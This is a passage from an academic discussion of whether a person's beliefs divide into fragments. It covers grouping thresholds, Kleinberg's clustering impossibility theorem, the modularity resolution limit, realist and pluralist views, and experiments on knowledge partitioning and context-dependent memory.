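Egan calls his chapter an advertisement for a research program, and many of the questions he raises concern rationality. In *Seeing and believing* (2008), he argued that being fragmented can be better. Someone who forms some of her beliefs unreliably may do well to isolate them, so that they don't spread by inference or misdirect too much of what she does. It can also help to have the right beliefs active in the right place. A driver in Baltimore can leave her beliefs about New Brunswick dormant, but she would do very badly if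 those were active and her beliefs about Baltimore were not.

We want to be able to say that one person's information is more widely available for guiding behavior than another's. Egan notes that we can't measure this by counting the fragments that contain the information, and that it isn't obvious how to compare the ranges of behavior that different fragments guide.

These cases are good evidence that beliefs are not always active, but weaker evidence that they come in groups. Lucille's case concerns a single fact, and we could describe it by saying when that fact guides her. Even the driver might have a separate set of cues for each street she knows. Quarantine does require groups, since the unreliable beliefs have to be kept apart from the rest. But the co-activation criterion can't establish that they are kept apart, because even if two beliefs guide someone on different occasions, she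 might still combine them when she thinks.

Johnston raises a deeper objection, that people sometimes need to reason with two conflicting bodies of belief at once. Her example is a smoker who resolves to quit after several failed attempts. The smoker's record suggests that she will smoke again, but to plan on quitting, she has to believe that she won't. She may have to rely on a view about whether she will smoke again when she decides whether to give away her cigarettes or make a promise to a friend. Johnston argues that the smoker should have both beliefs and that they can't be in fragments that never interact. On her account, the beliefs come from different modes of reasoning, each a collection of rules and habits that has developed around a common kind of problem.

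Johnston aims this objection at theorists who use fragments to keep inconsistent beliefs apart. She exempts those who define fragments by access, because their definition puts any beliefs someone uses in one episode of reasoning in the same fragment. For the same reason, the objection does not apply to the co-activation criterion, but that criterion has the drawback of allowing a fragment to contain a contradiction.

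A defender could question whether the smoker has contradictory beliefs. She might think only that she will probably quit if she gives her cigarettes away and probably won't if she keeps them. These beliefs are consistent, and they explain why she would give the cigarettes away. This description fits less well if she also sincerely promises her friend that she will never smoke again, while privately expecting to fail. To decide between the two descriptions, we would have to find out what she believes as she makes the promise, and her conduct may be compatible with both.

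## Whether there is a fact about the boundaries

Shared access, joint use, common storage and co-activation all come in degrees. Two beliefs may be available together in most situations or in only a few, a person may combine them in a second or in a minute, and two stores may be more or less separate. Long proofs also show that joint use isn't always transitive. To divide beliefs into fragments using relations like these, a theorist has to decide how strong a link must be to put two beliefs in the same fragment, and what to do when a belief is strongly linked to two others that are only weakly linked to each other. If the facts about a person don't settle these decisions, the theorist has partly created the boundaries.

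### Four beliefs

Suppose Tom believes that (A) the ferry leaves at nine, (B) the harbor café opens at eight, (C) Ines owns the café, and (D) Ines plays the trumpet. A psychologist reminds him of one belief and records whether another comes to mind within five seconds. She repeats this many times for every pair, and the result is the same whichever of the two she mentions. The strength of the link between two beliefs is the proportion of trials in which one brings the other to mind in that time. The link is 0.9 between A and B, 0.7 between B and C, 0.9 between C and D, and 0.2 for each of the other three pairs.

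If the psychologist requires a link of at least 0.95, no two of Tom's beliefs share a fragment, so he has four fragments. If she requires 0.8, he has two, {A, B} and {C, D}.

At 0.6, the link between B and C also counts, and the result depends on how she forms groups. She might put two beliefs in the same fragment whenever a chain of strong enough links connects them. All four beliefs are then in one fragment, although the ferry rarely reminds Tom of the trumpet. Or she might require a strong enough link between every two beliefs in a fragment. Tom then has three overlapping fragments, {A, B}, {B, C} and {C, D}.

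She could also start with four separate beliefs, keep joining the two groups with the highest average link between them, and stop when the highest average is below the threshold. The average link between {A, B} and {C, D} is (0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2)/4, or 0.325, so with a threshold of 0.6, Tom has two fragments.

| Link required | Chaining | Every member linked to every other | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
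| 0.95 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 3, overlapping | 2 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 3, overlapping | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One natural choice is the number of fragments that holds over the widest range of thresholds. With chaining, Tom has one fragment at every threshold up to 0.7, two between 0.7 and 0.9, and four above 0.9, so he would count as having one.

But suppose the psychologist had counted a success only when Tom recalled the second belief on three trials in a row. If the trials are independent, his links of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 become about 0.73, 0.34 and 0.01. The range that gives one fragment is now 0.34 wide and the range that gives two is 0.39 wide, so he would count as having two. The new scoring changes neither Tom's memory nor the order of his links from strongest to weakest.

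### No perfect grouping rule

One might hope that a better grouping rule would remove these choices. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no rule can meet three simple conditions at once. The rules he considered start from the distances between items, with closely related items near each other, and produce a partition. In plain words, the conditions are:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same positive number doesn't change the groups. It makes no difference, for example, whether one measures in seconds or milliseconds.
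- **Richness:** for every possible partition of the items, there are some distances that would lead the rule to produce it.
- **Consistency:** the groups stay the same if no two items in the same group move farther apart and no two items in different groups move closer together.

These conditions conflict. Let the distance between two of Tom's beliefs be the number of seconds he takes to get from one to the other. By richness, some set of times would put all four beliefs in separate fragments, and another set would put them all in one. If we multiply the times in the second set by a number large enough to make each longer than the corresponding time in the first, Tom still has one fragment, by scale invariance. But we could also get these times by lengthening those in the first set, where every distance is between beliefs in different fragments, so by consistency he has four.

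Kleinberg wrote about clustering data in general, not about belief, so applying his theorem to fragments extends his work. Applied this way, it shows that a theorist who groups beliefs by distance alone has to give up at least one of the theorem's conditions. If she uses chaining with a fixed time limit, she gives up scale invariance, and someone who thought at half speed might have more fragments than Tom. If she decides in advance that everyone has two fragments, she gives up richness.

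Consistency is probably the easiest condition to give up for beliefs. Suppose someone has 40 loosely connected beliefs about his town, all in one fragment. He studies its streets for one quiz and its railway for another, until the 20 street beliefs are very close to each other and so are the 20 railway beliefs. The distances between the two groups shrink only slightly. Consistency requires that he still have one fragment, because no distance has grown, but it would be reasonable to say that he now has two.

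The theorem shows that no rule can meet all three conditions for every possible set of distances, but a particular person's beliefs could still have a best division. If someone's beliefs were in two tight groups far apart, rules that violate different conditions could still divide them the same way. The theorem also doesn't cover Lewis's overlapping fragments, or theorists who use information other than distances, such as where Tom acquired each belief.

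### A score that depends on everything else

Another way to avoid choosing a threshold is to give every possible division a score and select the highest. Researchers who study networks often use a score called modularity, which compares the links inside each group with the number one would expect if the links were random. For a network with *L* links, it is

*Q* = Σ [ *l*ₛ/*L* − (*d*ₛ/2*L*)² ],

where the sum is over the groups, *l*ₛ is the number of links inside group *s*, and *d*ₛ is the total number of link ends attached to its members.

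Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007) showed in *Resolution limit in community detection* that the division with the highest modularity can miss small groups, however distinct they are. In one example, 30 groups of five members form a ring. Every member is linked to the other four in its group, and a single link joins each group to the next. The 30 groups are obvious, but merging neighboring groups into 15 pairs gives a higher modularity.

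They don't discuss belief either, but we can imagine that the groups are a woman's hobbies and that she has five beliefs about each. If she has *n* hobbies, the two divisions score as follows:

| Division | Modularity | 20 hobbies | 30 hobbies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fragment for each hobby | 1 − 1/11 − 1/*n* | 0.859 | 0.876 |
| One fragment for each pair of neighboring hobbies | 1 − 1/22 − 2/*n* | 0.855 | 0.888 |

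Merging becomes better once she has more than 22 hobbies. With 20, her beliefs about chess and her beliefs about knitting are in different fragments. If she takes up ten more, those beliefs may end up in the same fragment, even though no link between any two of them has changed.

*Community detection in graphs* (2009) notes that in a large network, the number of links expected by chance between two small groups can be less than one. A single link between them then counts as a sign that they belong together. According to *Identifying network communities with a high resolution* (2007), one false link is enough to make two small communities inseparable by this method. If an experimenter once wrongly recorded that a bishop had reminded the woman of a knitting needle, that error could put her two hobbies in one fragment.

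The problem also occurs in real networks. When Fortunato and Barthélemy looked inside the nine groups that maximized modularity in a network of yeast genes, they found 57 smaller ones, each of which also counted as a group by modularity's standard. But the limit comes from the method rather than from networks themselves. *Absence of a resolution limit in in-block nestedness* (2020) is about a different score that doesn't have it.

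Fortunato and Barthélemy conclude that researchers need a local definition of a community, one that doesn't depend on the size of the whole network. The same seems true of fragments. Whether a woman's beliefs about chess and knitting share a fragment shouldn't depend on whether she has taken up fishing. A fixed threshold for each link does better in this respect, but someone has to choose it.

### Realists

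A realist about fragments holds that one division is correct. When three grouping rules give three answers about Tom, the realist can say that the rules are fallible ways of finding out how his memory works, just as three thermometers may give different readings of the same fever.

Pictures in Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) illustrate the realist view. A program printed rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white, to make a row of black bars, and then added random errors. Two people looking at a noisy picture might disagree about where a bar ended, but anyone who could read the program would know. For a realist, the strengths of Tom's links are like the noisy dots. Perhaps A and B are in one store and C and D in another, and the link between B and C is strong only because Tom buys coffee from Ines every morning and has often thought of the two together.

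Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue that a complete account of the mind has to explain how it organizes stored information. If they are right, there is presumably a fact about how that information is structured. But the structure need not consist of separate parts, since a memory with links of every strength and no gaps would also have a structure.

Dennett also made pictures in nearly the opposite way, starting with black dots that were densest around five centers and thinned out gradually on either side. He then sharpened the edges with a procedure that repeatedly picked three dots in a column and changed them all to the color of the majority. The result looks much like the noisy bars, though it started without any sharp edges. Something similar could happen when an experimenter makes Tom answer yes or no. Small differences in how easily he recalls things might become clear differences in what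 he says, and his beliefs would seem to fall into neater groups than his memory contains.

A careful observer can tell Dennett's two kinds of picture apart because their edges are in slightly different places. Realists could likewise look for evidence about the process that produces Tom's answers. But even if his answers fell into clean groups, that alone would not show that his memories did.

A realist about the boundaries need not think that fragments are stored separately. In a footnote, Elga and Rayo describe a realist who holds that there is a single objective fact about which access table represents a person's mental state. This realist might look for the table through radical interpretation, working out what the person believes and wants from her whole pattern of behavior. Elga and Rayo's two requirements, that a table cover her behavior and be systematic, would be part of the theory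 that determines which table is correct. But two tables may meet these requirements equally well, as Jack's two-row and four-row tables seemed to. This realist must then find a further requirement or accept that there is no single correct table.

### Modelers

The same footnote describes what Elga and Rayo call a "modeling" approach. Theorists who adopt it judge an access table by how fruitful it is and make no claim about which table a person really has. They treat the two requirements as advice on building good models. Egan similarly thinks the right way to individuate fragments probably depends on the theorist's purposes and on which differences between people the theory should capture.

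Scientists often take this approach, though it can sound like giving up. As Dennett points out, engineers use Newton's mechanics for most calculations even though Einstein's is more accurate. The simpler theory gives good enough answers with much less work.

The approach also doesn't make all models equally good. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects to be wrong fairly often. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but has to calculate more for each bet. Both can get rich, but someone who bet on a pattern that wasn't there would not. Dennett says this is why people make money by selling astrology but not by betting on it.

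Someone predicting what Tom will think of in the five seconds after he hears about the ferry might divide his beliefs into two fragments. Someone who wants to know what he could be thinking about ten minutes later, after one thought has led to another, might prefer one. They are making different predictions about the same links, and both may be right.

The modeler has more trouble with explanation. Lewis's fragments are supposed to explain why he didn't notice a contradiction, but a theorist's choice of model can't explain that, since Lewis would have missed it whatever model anyone used. The modeler's best reply is that a useful model describes a real pattern in what Lewis was disposed to do, and that this pattern explains why he missed the contradiction.

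She then needs to say which patterns are real. Dennett says a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than listing them item by item. One of his pictures has 900 dots, so listing them takes 900 bits. For a picture with few errors, describing the bars and then listing the exceptions is much shorter. Fragments can pass this test if people's beliefs switch on and off in groups, which is also the reply to Norby's charge that fragments merely redescribe behavior. But the test is fairly easy to pass. If Tom had hundreds of beliefs, several different ways of dividing them might each give a shorter description than a complete list, and all of them would count as real under Dennett's test.

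### Pluralists

Dennett accepts this result. He says there could be "two different, but equally real, patterns" in the same data, and that the choice between them would be up to the observer. A pluralist about fragments agrees that there can be more than one real division, but holds that once we have said what we want to explain, the facts about the person determine which division explains it.

One way to defend this view is to use the philosopher Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds, on which a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Tigers share many features because they inherit them from common ancestors and breed with each other. A tiger without stripes is still a tiger, and there may be no feature that every tiger must have. A fragment could be a kind in this sense. Its beliefs might tend to come to mind together, combine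 quickly and change together because the mind has filed them under one heading, even if a few of them lacked one of these properties.

A mind could contain several such mechanisms. Suppose a woman knows two facts about birds and two about wine, and she learned one of each in a café and the others in a library. Suppose also that her surroundings determine which facts she recalls, while subject matter determines which ones she reconsiders when she finds a mistake.

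| | Learned in the café | Learned in the library |
|---|---|---|
| **Birds** | Warblers pass through in May | Wrens nest in holes |
| **Wine** | Rioja comes from Spain | Chablis is white |

We should group the facts by column to predict what she will remember in the café, and by row to predict what she will doubt after discovering that her usual source on birds is unreliable. Neither division is a finer version of the other, and a mechanism supports each. Asking which of them gives her real fragments would be a mistake. *Identifying network communities with a high resolution* makes a similar point about people, whom the head of the United Nations would group by country and a pupil would group by school class.

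The requirement of a mechanism keeps pluralists from having to accept a new set of fragments for every purpose anyone might have. A theorist may have some use for the groups that result from a threshold of 0.6, but she has not found a kind unless something in Tom's mind treats links above 0.6 differently from links below it.

Millhouse (2021) proposes another limit. He judges whether a system has a pattern by how difficult it is to interpret the system faithfully as having it, and he argues that a short program can compute the interpretation when the fit is good. By this standard, a division that matched Tom's memory only with a long list of special cases would fit poorly, however useful someone found it. Millhouse presents his criterion as more strongly realist than Dennett's, but it doesn't obviously limit a person to one division, because in the example "group by where she learned it"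 and "group by subject" are both short instructions.

We can resolve some apparent disagreements about fragments without any of these positions. Dennett discusses the philosopher Donald Davidson's comparison of rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. One report can give a day's temperature as 32 degrees Fahrenheit and another as 0 degrees Celsius without conflict. Describing Lewis as having two overlapping fragments likewise doesn't conflict with describing him as having three separate ones, since both descriptions make the same predictions.

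Dennett thinks rival interpretations can differ more than this. In his example, Jones and Brown both try to predict what Ella will do. They usually agree, but sometimes one expects her to order steak and the other lobster. Each is right some of the time, and there may be no pattern in their successes that either could use to improve. If two divisions of Tom's beliefs were like this, the pluralist could not choose between them by asking what each was for, because both would be for predicting what he does. The modeler's description would fit that case better.

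### Vague boundaries and arbitrary ones

A boundary can be unclear without being arbitrary. Nobody can say exactly where a hill ends and a valley begins, but two hills with a deep valley between them count as two hills wherever we reasonably draw the line.

Suppose again that Lewis's beliefs about Princeton form two dense clusters, and that it is vague where his belief about the station café belongs. This does little harm. If he fails to combine a belief from one cluster with one from the other, the explanation doesn't depend on where the café belief belongs. A realist can accept this kind of vagueness and still hold that there is one correct division, just as there can be a fact about how many hills there are even if it is vague where each hill ends.

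The case is different if the groups themselves change with the threshold. A woman's beliefs might form five groups at a threshold of 0.6 and three at 0.5, and the three might not be mergers of the five because the theorist also switched grouping methods. The groups then have no stable core, and any explanation that cites her fragments depends on the theorist's settings.

Tom's case is somewhere in between. At any threshold above 0.2 and up to 0.9, every method puts A with B and C with D, but the methods differ in whether they group the two pairs together. If the link between B and C were 0.3 instead of 0.7, all three methods would give {A, B} and {C, D} at every threshold above 0.3 and up to 0.9. A psychologist's choice of 0.6 over 0.5 would still be arbitrary, but the division wouldn't depend on it.

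### Testing for stability

This suggests that we can test how arbitrary a division of beliefs into fragments is by varying the threshold, the grouping method and the task, and by comparing the divisions that different criteria produce. A division is less arbitrary if it stays largely the same across all of these.

The psychologist could apply the test to Tom by using each of the three methods at thresholds of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, which gives nine ways to group his beliefs. She would then count how many of the nine groupings put each pair of beliefs in the same group.

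| Pair | Times together if the B–C link is 0.7 | Times together if it is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| C and D | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| B and C | 4 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| A and D | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Every count in the right-hand column is either nine or zero, so the division into {A, B} and {C, D} is stable over this range. In the other column, the two pairs are stable but the boundary between them varies.

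Next she would change the task, perhaps by asking Tom to plan a morning at the harbor or by showing him photographs instead of speaking to him. The test requires that beliefs which come to mind together in one set of tasks also tend to do so in another. It doesn't require the same beliefs to be available in every task, since Lewis's beliefs about the railroad were not available to him on Nassau Street.

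Finally, she would group the beliefs by a different criterion, joint use. She could ask Tom whether he has time for coffee before the ferry and record how long he takes to answer. He can answer only by combining A and B. If the groups match those she found by recall, she has better evidence that they are not just a product of her method.

Agreement between criteria counts for more when they could easily have disagreed. Access and co-activation are bound to agree to some extent, so it would be more impressive if the groups she found by recall also predicted which contradictions Tom overlooked or matched the places where he had learned things.

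Stable results can still be wrong. In simulations designed to be plausible for cognitive research, Toffalini et al. (2022) found that none of the popular clustering methods they tested adequately distinguished data with two true clusters from data with one. Even a modest correlation between measurements could make the methods find several clusters where there were none. None of the published studies they reviewed had concluded that there was only one cluster, which they regard as a possible sign of extreme publication bias. Several methods might therefore agree on two fragments because they all tend to find too many clusters. The psychologist could check for this by running the same analysis on simulated people whose beliefs have links of smoothly varying strength and no groups. Tom's division would count in favor of fragments only if it was clearly more stable than the divisions found in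 the simulated people.

She also has to choose which thresholds, methods and tasks to try. If she had included a threshold of 0.95, A and B would not have been together every time. The result still depends on her choices, though the test makes it depend less on any one of them. She can announce the range before she sees the data, and others can check whether a wider one would change the result.

A realist might object that a division could be real and still fail the test. Tom could have two stores and search both so quickly that the division never showed in anything he did. That is possible, but fragments are meant to explain why he recalls one thing and not another, and such a division wouldn't explain that.

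The results could favor any of the three positions. If the same division survived every change and all the criteria agreed on it, the realist would be right about Tom, apart from a few vague cases. If one division was stable for recall and a different one for revising beliefs, that would support the pluralist. If the groups changed with every new setting, theorists could still model him with fragments but would have no grounds for saying how many he had. The answer may differ between people, and even between subjects for one person. A woman's beliefs about two cities she has lived in might divide cleanly even if her beliefs about chess do not divide at all.

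## Whether people's beliefs divide along stable lines

Bendaña and Mandelbaum draw a testable prediction from their theory. If the mind keeps information in separate fragments, changing an irrelevant feature of a person's situation should sometimes change her answer to the same question. If all her beliefs guide her at once, the change should make no difference.

Psychologists have found many such effects of context, but one may come from a single memory that includes the context, as with the dog and the bell.

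### Fire experts

Firefighters sometimes light a fire in the path of a bush fire to starve it of fuel. This second fire, called a back-burn, is governed by the same physics as the bush fire. Any fire tends to spread uphill and with the wind. If the wind is blowing downhill, the fire's direction depends on whether the slope or the wind has more influence.

Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000), in *Knowledge partitioning*, asked experts to predict how bush fires would spread. The experts were usually accurate, but they made large errors when wind and slope opposed each other. In a second experiment, the researchers described physically identical fires either as back-burns or as fires to be controlled. The experts expected a back-burn to climb the slope against the wind, but expected the same fire to run downhill with the wind when it was described as one to be controlled. Novices' predictions did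 not depend on the description in this way.

The experts had probably learned this from experience. Firefighters light back-burns only when the wind is light, so slope usually matters more in those fires, whereas most fires they have to control occur in strong winds, which usually matter more than slope. The label was a good guide to whether wind or slope would matter more, but it added no information once the experts knew the wind and slope.

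This experiment comes closest to measuring co-activation, because it shows which information guided a prediction. It is weaker evidence of a boundary, because two explanations would lead to the same predictions. An expert could have had one body of information about wind and another about slope, and used one or the other depending on the label. Or he could have had a single mistaken rule, that slope counts for more in a back-burn than in other fires.

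In *Expertise in the management of bushfires*, Lewandowsky, Dunn and colleagues also describe two ways to improve the experts' predictions, one of which they found by comparing training methods. Better predictions could mean that the experts had merged two bodies of knowledge, or only that they had learned to give the terrain more weight.

### Learning half a curve

Experiments with novices allow more control, because the experimenter knows what each person has learned and in which context. Lewandowsky, Kalish and Ngang (2002), in *Simplified learning in complex situations*, taught people a U-shaped relation between wind speed and the speed of a fire on a slope. As a light downhill wind strengthens, it slows a fire that is climbing the slope. Past a certain point, the wind drives the fire downhill instead, and the fire then moves faster as the wind strengthens.

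Most examples from the falling half of the curve were labeled "back-burn", and most from the rising half were labeled "to-be-controlled". Nobody needed the labels, since the wind speed alone was enough to work out the answer.

In the test that followed, people used the labels anyway. When a strong wind appeared with the label "back-burn", they extended the falling half of the curve, even though they had learned that fires speed up in strong winds. Their answers were similar to those of a control group that had learned only the falling half. The reverse happened with the other label.

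This is better evidence than the fire experts' predictions because it includes a comparison with control groups. What people had learned under one label seemed not to affect what they did under the other, as one would expect if the two halves were in separate fragments. But the same result might occur if people stored all the examples in a single memory, each with its label, and consulted only those with the right label.

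### Two lines and two colors

Yang and Lewandowsky extended the method to categories. In one version of their task, people saw rectangles of various heights, each with a vertical bar somewhere inside. If we plot each rectangle's height against the position of its bar, category A lies in a diagonal band between two parallel lines, and category B lies above the upper line or below the lower one.

During training, people saw only figures close to one of the two lines. Figures near the upper line were one color, for example red, and those near the lower line were another, such as green. Half of the figures in each color were in category A, so color alone didn't help people choose a category, but they could use it to tell which line they needed.

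In the test, figures from anywhere on the plot appeared in both colors. A person who had learned the whole band would put a figure far above the upper line in category B, whatever its color. A person who used only the lower line for green figures would put the same figure in category A when it was green, because it was on the band's side of that line, and in category B when it was red.

Some people divided their knowledge consistently. *Context-gated knowledge partitioning in categorization* (2003) reports, from four experiments, that a significant proportion of participants learned separate strategies and chose between them by context. Knowledge that these participants demonstrably used in one context had no effect on their answers in the other.

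Yang and Lewandowsky (2004), in *Knowledge partitioning in categorization*, then tested whether a single memory could explain this. In an exemplar model, a person remembers individual examples and classifies a new figure by its similarity to them. Color can count toward this similarity, so an exemplar model is one version of the idea that a single store includes the context. The exemplar model they tested could not reproduce the answers of people who partitioned their knowledge. A model that also contained rules could, because it learned to connect a different rule with each color.

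This result is evidence against only one kind of undivided memory. In *Learning the context of a category*, Navarro describes a statistical model that learns both how to categorize objects and in which contexts to apply that knowledge. Such a learner could treat red and green figures differently while representing both colors, and the relation between them, in one model. Seeing how people respond to new information could help show whether they learn this way. Suppose a partitioner discovered, while sorting green figures, that the upper line had moved. If she immediately adjusted her answers for red figures too, there would be less reason to think she kept the two rules apart.

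### A population of linear experts

Michael Kalish, Lewandowsky and John Kruschke gave a general account of these results in *Population of Linear Experts* (2004). Their model, POLE, is a mixture of experts. It contains many simple predictors, called experts, that each represent a straight line, and a gate that selects among them. The gate learns from feedback which expert to use for each input, which can include the context. The model then represents a curve as several straight pieces.

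The POLE model assumes that people partition their knowledge whenever a task is complex. Suppose that for a certain wind speed one expert's output is 20 and another's is 80, and that the gate chooses each half of the time. If a person is asked about that wind speed repeatedly, POLE predicts some answers near 20, others near 80, and hardly any in between, whereas a person who averaged the two would keep answering about 50. *Population of Linear Experts* reports three experiments in which people's answers formed separate clusters.

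Checking whether a person's answers cluster is a useful test, because we wouldn't expect clusters from someone who blends everything she knows. Clusters don't prove that she has two separate stores of beliefs, since someone with a single opinion that the answer is either 20 or 80 might also alternate between those answers.

POLE also shows how the number of parts depends on the form a theorist allows them to take. A U-shaped function needs at least two experts if each must be a straight line, but only one if experts can be curved. Proulx, Hélie and colleagues (2007), in *Using knowledge partitioning to investigate the psychological plausibility of mixtures of experts*, found that some people used curved rules and still divided the task between those rules. They concluded that mixtures of experts are adequate models of human learning, but that POLE goes too far in making every expert linear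 and predicting partitioning everywhere.

### When partitioning fails to appear

Proulx and colleagues reached this conclusion by varying the original fire task. When they added irrelevant information to the display, a smaller proportion of people partitioned. With more training sessions, partitioning into straight lines seemed to disappear. Curved partitioning remained, which they attributed to people's inability to judge where the U reached its lowest point.

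The difficulty of the task also affects whether context shifts people's answers. Lewandowsky's laboratory gave each of 81 volunteers one of four versions of the task with two lines and two colors, and 71 learned it well enough to be included in the analysis. Context shifted their answers as expected in three of the versions. The exception used plain rectangles, which people could sort by comparing height with width and learned much faster than the other figures.

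The researchers then tried to make the task with plain rectangles harder to learn. Tilting the rectangles by 10 degrees did not slow learning, and no clear partitioning appeared. Changing the direction of the two lines slowed learning, and partitioning appeared, although only 13 of the 21 volunteers learned well enough to be included in the analysis. The researchers suggest that people partition a task when it is hard enough to be worth simplifying.

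In the three original versions where context mattered, it changed the proportion of category A answers for figures outside the band by only about 0.2 to 0.3. An average like this could come from a quarter of the people switching rules completely, which would be evidence of a sharp division in a few people, or from everyone switching a quarter of the time, which would be evidence that color weakly influences everyone. To find out which, the researchers compared each person's answers in each color with three templates, for the upper line alone, the lower line alone and the whole band, and chose the closest. Across all the experiments, they sorted 100 people as follows.

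| How the person classified new figures | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Used only the matching line for each color | 14 |
| Used only the matching line for one color, but not for the other | 17 |
| Used the whole band for both colors | 58 |
| No identifiable strategy | 11 |

The method chose the nearest template even if none fitted well. If each template were equally likely to be nearest for someone answering at random, that person would have a one in nine chance of counting as a complete partitioner. Random answering could therefore account for some of the 14, but not easily for the whole pattern, because everyone in the table had learned to do the task better than chance and the averages shifted in opposite directions above and below the band. In Yang and Lewandowsky's earlier studies, about a third of the participants partitioned completely.

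People also differ in other tasks. In *Knowledge partitioning in forecasting*, Yang and Lee taught people to predict the position of a target that moved in a wave. When the context varied systematically with the movement, some learned to rely on the context and others did not, though learning was good overall.

For the few people who partition completely, the evidence supports a determinate division of what they know about one task. An Elga and Rayo access table for such a person would need a row for each color, and nobody would have to choose a threshold to see the difference. But the experimenter supplied the two colors and paired each with a line, so the result provides little evidence about how many rows the same person would need for her knowledge of her own town, where nobody has arranged the cues.

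### Bringing the pieces together

A partition that a person can easily undo is a weaker boundary than one that persists. In *Error-driven knowledge restructuring in categorization*, Kalish, Lewandowsky and Davies studied when people switch strategies while learning categories. People sometimes keep a convenient strategy that works imperfectly. Kalish and colleagues concluded from three experiments that people reorganize what they know only if they are dissatisfied with it and have a usable alternative.

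The joint-use criterion is hard to apply when someone keeps two partial rules separate only because they have worked well enough so far, and could combine them as soon as she had a reason to. If the criterion requires her to actually combine them, they are in different fragments. If it requires only that she could combine them immediately, they may be in the same fragment.

The ability to combine partial rules also varies with working memory capacity, the amount of information a person can keep in mind and work with at once. Sewell and Lewandowsky (2012), in *Attention and Working Memory Capacity*, found this relation in a task where people had to coordinate partial knowledge of categories in a new way. So a failure to combine such pieces may reflect a limited general capacity, like Mira's with her friends' free evenings, rather than a boundary between fragments.

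### Divers and doorways

Research on context-dependent memory asks whether people recall more in the place where they learned something. It measures access directly. Duncan Godden and Alan Baddeley (1975), in *Context-dependent memory in two natural environments*, had 18 members of a diving club learn lists of 36 words on land or underwater and then recall them in the same place or the other one. The average number of words recalled was:

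| | Recalled on land | Recalled underwater |
|---|---|---|
| Learned on land | 13.5 | 8.6 |
| Learned underwater | 8.4 | 11.4 |

In a second experiment, getting into the water and out again before a test on land made little difference to recall. This suggests that the divers didn't recall less after a change of place just because the move distracted them.

This is a large effect, but it is not much like a boundary. The divers recalled on average about 12.5 words when they learned and recalled them in the same place and 8.5 when the places differed, or about two-thirds as many. If the lists had been in separate fragments that the divers could access only on land or only underwater, they should have recalled almost nothing in the wrong place. The effect also depends on the form of the test. When Godden and Baddeley later showed divers the words and asked which ones they recognized, it no longer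 mattered whether the places matched.

In *Environmental context-dependent memory*, a review and meta-analysis, Steven Smith and Edward Vela (2001) found that people remembered more when tested in the place where they had learned the material. The average effect was reliable but modest, at 0.28 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen person tested in the original place would do better than a randomly chosen person tested elsewhere about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

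People can also reduce the effect without returning to the original place. In *Remembering in and out of context* (1979), Smith found that people who pictured the room where they had learned a list recalled about as much as people who went back to the room. If being in a place activates a fragment, thinking of the place can activate it too, so a person's location is a poor guide to which fragments are active.

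Jaap Murre repeated the diving experiment in *The Godden and Baddeley (1975) experiment on context-dependent memory on land and underwater* (2021) and did not find that recall was better in the place where the learning had happened. One failed replication doesn't invalidate Smith and Vela's average, which rests on many other experiments, but it is a reason not to treat the original numbers as typical.

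In *Walking through doorways causes forgetting*, Gabriel Radvansky, Sabine Krawietz and Andrea Tamplin (2011) had people carry objects from table to table and tested their memory for what they were carrying or had just put down. People made more mistakes after going through a doorway than after crossing the same distance within one room. This doorway effect seems to support the view that people open a new fragment in each room. Returning to the first room did not restore their memory, which is a problem for anyone who thinks they stored the object under that room, because going back should then have helped. Radvansky and his colleagues think people divide their experience into events, and that a doorway marks the start of a new one.

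In *Doorways do not always cause forgetting*, Jessica McFadyen and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments with virtual reality, videos and real rooms, and found no significant effect of doorways on forgetting overall. But when people also had to do a second task that loaded their working memory, they became more likely to accept wrong objects after a doorway. Whether a doorway divides a person's memory may depend on what else she is doing, so a theorist who wanted to count one fragment per room would have to specify how busy the person was.

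### The retracted cause of a fire

In both kinds of experiment discussed so far, people fail to use something they learned in a different context. In research on the continued influence of misinformation, by contrast, people learn a claim about an event and, minutes later in the same place, its correction.

Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the continued influence effect*, had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. One message said that a closet contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. A later one corrected this, saying the closet had been empty. Most participants could recall the correction when asked. Yet when they had to explain features of the fire, such as the cause of the explosions, they still referred to the paint and the gas.

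These people had the information they needed to rule out the paint, so by the joint-use criterion, the correction and the story of the fire seem to have been in different fragments. The access criterion gives a less obvious answer. Participants could produce the correction when asked about corrections, but that doesn't show that it was available when they were asked about explosions, which is a different elicitation condition. An access table might therefore need a separate row for each question, even when both are on the same sheet of paper.

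Psychologists have proposed two main explanations, which correspond roughly to these two criteria. The first is that retrieval fails, so the question about explosions reminds people of the paint but not the correction. The second is that integration fails, because people build a mental model of the event in which the paint explains the explosions, then store the correction without rebuilding the model, since removing the paint would leave the explosions unexplained.

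Johnson and Seifert found support for the second explanation. People relied less on the paint when the messages offered another cause by mentioning evidence of arson, as we would expect if people are reluctant to leave a gap in the story. This result doesn't rule out failed retrieval, because a memorable alternative might also come to mind first and keep people from thinking of the paint.

Later tests have the same difficulty. In *Reminders and repetition of misinformation*, Ullrich Ecker, Joshua Hogan and Lewandowsky (2017) compared corrections that repeated the original claim with corrections that did not. Those that repeated the claim worked better, though they should have worked worse if the only problem were that repetition makes a claim more familiar. This is probably because people notice a conflict more easily when they see both sides together, which fits the integration account.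 But a correction that names the claim may also be easier to retrieve the next time the claim comes to mind.

In *Working memory capacity, short-term memory capacity, and the continued influence effect* (2018), Christopher Brydges, Gilles Gignac and Ecker found that people with a greater working memory capacity relied less on retracted information. This resembles Sewell and Lewandowsky's result with categories.

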